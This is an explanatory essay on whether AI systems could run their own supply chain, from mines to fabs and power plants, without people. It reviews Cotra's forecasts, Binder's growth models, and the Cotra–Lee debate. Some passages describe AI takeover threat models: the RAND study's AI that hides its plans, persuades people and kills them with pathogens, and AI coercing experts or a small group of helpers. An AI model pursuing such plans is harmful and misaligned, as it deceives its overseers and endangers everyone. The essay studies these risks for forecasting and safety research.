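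## Could machines keep the AI supply chain running

A machine shop that fills an AI system's orders needs steel, electricity and spare parts, and people help produce all of them. To do without people, an AI system would need machines for every job from the mine to the chip factory and the power station, including repairing the machines. Some researchers think this could happen within a decade, while others doubt it will happen within their lifetimes.

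### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, uses the title term to cover AI systems along with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. To qualify, all of these together would have to let the AI systems go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

To stay switched on, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and chips. To run more copies of themselves, they could at first shrink their models to fit more on the same hardware. Once that stopped helping, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would also need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

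An AI model capable of all this would still fail the test if nobody had put it to work. If people still maintained the power plants, for example, the model might not have enough robots in place to keep the grid running after those people died. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind. In January 2026 she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

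### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra later defined three milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to a sector's output if either the people or the machines disappeared. Farming today has not reached any of them. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because no one would operate the tractors. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the output requires both people and machines.

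A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce some output without people. It reaches parity when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess reached supremacy long ago, because a person advising a chess program can only slow it down. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern, with normal output set at 100.

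| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 8 |
| Parity | 8 | 7 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 1 |

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, power plants and the makers of fab equipment. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then reach the same milestones mainly as companies installed AI in enough places and built enough actuators for it.

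Adequacy in AI production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency, because machines wear out. Suppose 15% of the machines in the supply chain wear out each year, and the machines by themselves can build only enough new ones to replace 5% of the total. They are adequate, because their output is above zero, but their number would halve about every seven years. If they could build 20% a year, their number would double about every 14 years. Nobody is likely to notice when a sector first becomes adequate, since no company would hand its work to machines that could barely do it.

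### An AI that killed its maintainers

A RAND study published in 2025 came to the question of maintenance by examining whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

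Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to keep acting after society began to collapse. The team concluded that it would need to aim for human extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and be able to keep operating without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that, in a severe enough pandemic, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

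This reasoning works well for pathogens but less well for the climate, because the most dangerous greenhouse gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. The Sociable's three minimum requirements for the climate scenario do not include surviving without maintainers. Loss of control also requires much less than extinction. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work.

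Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, makes a related point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. He argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because it would lose the people who run the grid and make its chips. Much of what those people know exists only in their heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy even while the experts were alive.

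A very capable AI might work out the missing skills for itself, but Heninger replies that it could not be sure of this without trying them, and that an AI making chips or running its own grid would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or coerce the experts, but they are numerous and scattered around the world. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, though Heninger notes that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources.

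The point about detection is weaker now that companies want AI to learn these skills. If Samsung put an AI model in charge of the maintenance robots in its planned unmanned fabs, the model would get years of practice with Samsung's approval. A trial of running the whole supply chain without people would still be conspicuous, because no company has an ordinary reason to keep people out of the mines, fabs and power stations at once.

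### Which industries would have to run

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates what work machines would have to take over. It starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. The latest full set is for 2017 and covers about 400 industries. Companion tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

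A single imaginary industry that makes its own equipment shows how the calculation works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* = $0.50 of materials and *d* = $0.10 of worn equipment, and requires *k* = $0.70 of equipment to be in place. The other $0.40 can go into new equipment, so output can grow at a rate of

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k* = 0.40/0.70 ≈ 0.57 a year,

which means that it doubles in about 1.2 years. For the whole economy, *x* is a list of every industry's output and the other quantities become tables:

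*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

*Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* is replacements for worn equipment, and *gKx* is new equipment. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix.

Binder then replaces the workers with capital. Robots that cost $30,000 each replace the physical workers, and the replacements for all workers need computing power. On the central estimate, a server with eight GPUs can replace more than a hundred workers, so computing takes up a surprisingly small share of the economy.

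| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | Not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | Not listed | 0.5% |

A supply chain that only has to build more machines doesn't need restaurants, schools or most consumer goods, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether a robot could cook dinner or look after a baby.

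### How much of the work needs hands

Binder next uses O*NET, a US database that breaks each occupation into work activities. Binder takes the occupations that the fastest-growing economy would need, weights their activities by the number of people who do them, and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

| Type of work | Share of labour | What would replace the worker |
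|---|---|---|
| Unneeded, or possible from a distance | More than half | AI software |
| Operating machines such as cranes | 6% | Extra sensors and an AI controller |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Robot arms and simple wheeled robots |
| Manual work in the field | About 11% | Machines for rough, heavy work outdoors |
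| Manual maintenance and repair | About 6% | Robots that can reach and handle existing equipment |

Manual work makes up 33% of the total. Binder attributes about half of that to factories, 32% to field work and 18% to maintenance and repair. Most of the work people could do remotely is routine, such as collecting data, filling in forms and coordinating a plant.

The broad division fits TSMC's experience during the pandemic, when only its equipment engineers had to be on site. Factories also offer the best conditions for automation, because their owners can redesign the building, the parts and the tools together. Construction happens outdoors, but much of it is moving large pieces into place, and cranes and excavators already supply the force needed.

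The exact percentages are less certain. Binder divides the manual work by occupation, so if an assembly worker spends an hour a day clearing jams, that hour still counts as factory work. Much of a mechanic's job is routine servicing, which could be easier to automate than the category suggests. Binder also writes that a rigorous study would grade each construction task by difficulty, but has not attempted one.

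Weighting by the number of workers also hides how essential a task is. Maintenance and repair is the smallest manual category, but factories, power stations and data centres eventually stop without it.

The tables are similarly limited because they combine millions of products into about 400 industries. They can show how much electronics a factory buys, but not that it depends on one part that only one company can make. They also cover only American production, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the economy as closed. The United States imports many of its chips and most of its rare-earth magnets, so some of the specialised work that AI depends on is done abroad by workers the American data do not count. Other rich countries' tables give similar growth rates, but these rates do not show whether a particular skill is missing.

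### The assumption of human-level AI

Binder's estimate assumes AI that can do essentially every remote job. Such a system would have to control things in real time, reason about space, predict how objects move and learn on the job. Binder argues that these skills would also let it operate machines. A person given the controls of an unfamiliar machine can usually manage it within hours and use it well within months.

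Present AI systems give some reason to doubt that these abilities will arrive together. They already produce proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet Figure's robots failed 44% of the time at tidying, making beds and folding towels in unfamiliar homes. Binder could fairly reply that no present system can do every remote job either. But the estimate then depends on an invention that hasn't been made, and Binder writes that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

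Binder guesses that today's machines would be unable to do a few percent of the tasks, even with such an AI. The hardest are routing cables and making repairs without being able to see the part. Binder expects better sensors and new equipment to reduce this share, and considers it acceptable for people to keep doing some of the work. That is acceptable if the goal is growth, but self-sufficiency by definition means that no people are available to do it.

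### How fast the economy could grow

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The table assumes that plants run around the clock with normal pauses for maintenance, and adds one obstacle at a time.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
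| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Time to build and install equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, so the result does not depend much on cheap robots. But this estimate is for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years if the economy starts with today's mix.

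Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides a similar process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. Better workers might double output, better-run companies might triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and double in number about once a year. In the third, which is the most speculative part of the note, very small machines build things atom by atom and might double in days or weeks.

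In the first stage, industry could expand enormously without becoming any less dependent on people. An AI system that managed every factory in the world by instructing workers through earpieces would have great power over production, but it would lose nearly all of that power if the workers stopped listening.

### Growth with people is not survival without them

If machines do 95% of the tasks and people do the other 5%, each unit of output needs a twentieth as much human work as before. The same workforce can then support 20 times the output, as Binder points out. In general, if people must do a share *s* of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/*s* before it needs more workers.

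This assumes that the people whose jobs disappear can do the tasks that remain. AI might teach them quickly, but 20-fold growth in chip production would still require some people from unrelated jobs, such as accounting, to become good at repairing vacuum chambers.

If every unit of output needs some work that no machine can do, output falls to zero when the people disappear, whether they did half of the work or a thousandth of it.

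| Share of work that only people can do | Possible growth with the same workforce | Lasting output without people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | None |
| 5% | 20-fold | None |
| 1% | 100-fold | None |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | None |
| Nothing | No limit from labour | Continues |

Production would stop at different times in different parts of the supply chain. A worn robot inside a chip tool might last for weeks and most GPUs for years, but the grid that powers them would probably fail within days. The AI systems would have to take over the most urgent human jobs first, even if other jobs took up far more working hours.

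The outlook is better if machines can do the remaining tasks, even badly. Suppose a product takes 95 hours of machine work and five hours of human work. If robots replace the people but take ten times as long, the product takes 145 machine-hours. Output then falls by about a third, assuming any machine can do any of the work. If the robots take a hundred times as long, the product takes 595 machine-hours and output falls by 84%, which still leaves the industry adequate in Cotra's sense.

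Real machines are specialised, so the robots that took over would have to be spare ones with suitable bodies. Still, the example shows why a slow, clumsy, general-purpose robot could matter more for self-sufficiency than a fast arm that does one job perfectly. But a company that wants higher output will usually buy the fast arm and keep a worker for the other tasks.

### Two forecasts

In 2026 Cotra debated the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has covered self-driving cars for years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they gave very different forecasts.

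| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | Not given | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | Not given | 10 to 20% |

They agree on more than you would expect from these numbers. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. He thinks AI could run a whole society by telling people with cameras and earpieces what to do, at least a decade before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to produce enough good robot bodies and put them everywhere they are needed.

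Cotra suspects that poor control is the main reason today's humanoids aren't useful. Lee places more importance on the hardware, including the limited sense of touch, which Brooks also considers a serious obstacle. The teleoperation results support Cotra's view for light work but not for heavy repairs.

Cotra's forecast also rests partly on the possibility that very intelligent AI systems might, without needing humanoid robots, direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades to develop. No existing machine provides a useful test of either view.

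### Enough robots, and the repair of robots

Cotra asked whether extrapolating the trend would be right if robots became good enough and production doubled every year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Ten yearly doublings would raise annual production to about 16 million in 2035 and bring the total built over those ten years to 33 million. That would give Cotra's forecast some support if the robots were useful and lasted.

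The recent trend is even faster, with production doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider it unreliable because it started from very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They also looked for physical limits on production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint. The scarcest parts are reducers, a class of gears that includes strain-wave gears, and the current supply would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

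These numbers suggest that a shortage of robot bodies would cause a delay of several years rather than several decades. But the estimate assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Even if a factory made ten million humanoids with human help, that would not prove that the humanoids could build a replacement factory on their own.

Lee's stronger objection is that robots need repairs. He gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Suppose the repair would take a skilled person 20 hours, including making the new part. Robots working at one-eighth of human speed would need 160 hours. A week has 168 hours, so a fleet of such robots would spend about 95% of its working time repairing itself. If the repair took more than 21 human hours, the fleet could not keep up.

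| Average time between breakdowns | Share of work spent on repairs at human speed | At one-eighth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% | 95% |
| 1,250 hours | 1.6% | 13% |
| 5,000 hours | 0.4% | 3% |

Better durability and faster work therefore reinforce each other. The 1,250 hours in the table are the total running time of Figure's robots at BMW, not a measured time between breakdowns. If general-purpose robots ran that long between breakdowns and could do their own repairs, Lee's example would no longer be a serious problem. No fleet has yet repaired itself, so it is unknown how much repair work such a fleet would need.

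### Delivery robots and the last worker

Lee is sceptical partly because of a visit, six years before the debate, to a university where the company Starship delivered lunch with small wheeled robots. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back, since they needed no major technical breakthrough. He also recalls that Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations long before anyone could predict when it would reach 99.99%.

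Some more recent forecasts, including those for driverless mine trucks and Holson's household challenges, have erred in the other direction. Lunch delivery is also a poor guide to chip production. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the financial reasons to automate a TSMC fab are much stronger. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply.

Lee asked in return whether the people in a fab really limit its output. If the machines set the pace and a few technicians keep them running, replacing the technicians saves their salaries but produces few extra chips. Automation would help more if a shortage of trained staff prevented companies from building new fabs, as it may in the United States.

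Self-sufficiency requires someone to automate even the jobs that are cheap to leave to people. Lee expects companies to let specialised machines do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. Factories have long done this, as IBM did with its printers. Cotra expects companies to race to automate every step, which is much more convincing for the work that limits chip supply than for the work of a technician who visits a quarry twice a year.

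### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what experienced workers know but have never written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from malfunctioning. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

In April 2025, AI models clearly lacked this knowledge. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, found that the models of the time could not produce a physically sound plan for machining one simple part, and attributed the failure to a lack of data. AI models have since become able to connect to an unfamiliar robot and program it within minutes, so the result is weak evidence about present systems.

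Cotra gives two reasons to expect AI to acquire tacit knowledge. Companies will train it on jobs in chip production that are profitable to automate, and more capable models will learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and improving. Binder adds that remote work also requires much tacit knowledge, so an AI that could do all remote jobs would have to be good at acquiring it. An AI model can also share what it learns with all its copies, while an engineer in Taiwan has to train each successor separately.

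Experiments take time, however intelligent the system planning them. If an AI system had to restore a failed chip process by trial and error, and needed 20 complete runs of two to three months each, one after another, it would take between three and five years. It might take far less time, because tests of individual steps would be much quicker and the system could test different settings on many wafers at once. Enough of the existing GPUs to be useful could probably last three to five years, but only if other machines had kept the power and cooling running since the first day.

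The most valuable jobs are the most likely to be in the training data. Collier asked about the thousands of less prominent upstream components, for which nobody has much reason to train a special model. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, just as language models learned many kinds of office work at around the same time. Her case therefore depends on robots becoming good at tasks that nobody trained them for. Physical Intelligence has reported only the first signs of that ability.

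### Scattered sites and redesigned machines

Many of the remaining jobs are also far apart. Cotra and Lee agree that a job exists if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, but Lee stresses that the person has to be in Chile. He makes the same point about people who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl through narrow spaces to connect them.

The number of sites can matter more than the number of hours of work to be done. Suppose 100,000 mines, plants and substations each need one person present at all times. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the sites need roughly 420,000 workers even if the workers have almost nothing to do. Travelling crews could cover the sites with fewer people, but only where a breakdown can wait for them to arrive.

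Robots that replaced the crews would also have to be stationed near every site, so a few excellent robots in a laboratory would not be enough. The replacements would need spare parts and a way to get through bad weather or around a blocked road.

Redesigning machines could make the robots' work much easier. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. With slide-out modules and guide pins, a robot could replace a failed pump in one simple movement and take it to a workshop, where another machine would have room to repair it. Data centres and airlines already make many repairs by swapping modules.

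Machines could keep the supply chain running on their own only if someone replaced or adapted enough of the old equipment before the people disappeared. New factories could use the new designs from the start, so a rapidly growing economy would soon have mostly suitable equipment. In slow-growing parts of the supply chain, such as water pipes and power lines, old equipment could remain essential for decades. Cotra's forecast is therefore more plausible if AI causes the industrial boom that Binder describes, and Lee's is more plausible if it does not.

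### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. Nobody appears to have published a proper count since.

Counting the people AI systems need to keep running would be difficult because AI shares most of its supply chain with everyone else. The same crew repairs a power line whether it serves a data centre or a town, and the same mine supplies copper for chips and for kettles. The count would also have to include the people who grow food for the essential workers. Input-output tables could show how much labour goes into each dollar of spending on data centres, but they wouldn't show how many workers AI systems could lose before they failed.

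Cotra wants researchers to map every step of the AI supply chain, record what people and machines do at each, and track the total over time. Cotra and Lee also discuss intermediate milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people to carry out its instructions. Cotra thinks it plausible that thousands of people and millions of robots could sustain a large AI population. Lee disagrees, because there are many scattered jobs that robots can't quite do.

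Reducing the number of people an AI system depends on would matter well before the number reached zero. A system that depends on tens of millions of people in many countries would need the cooperation of whole societies. If it depended on a few thousand, Cotra warns, it might need only a small group that was willing to help or could be coerced.
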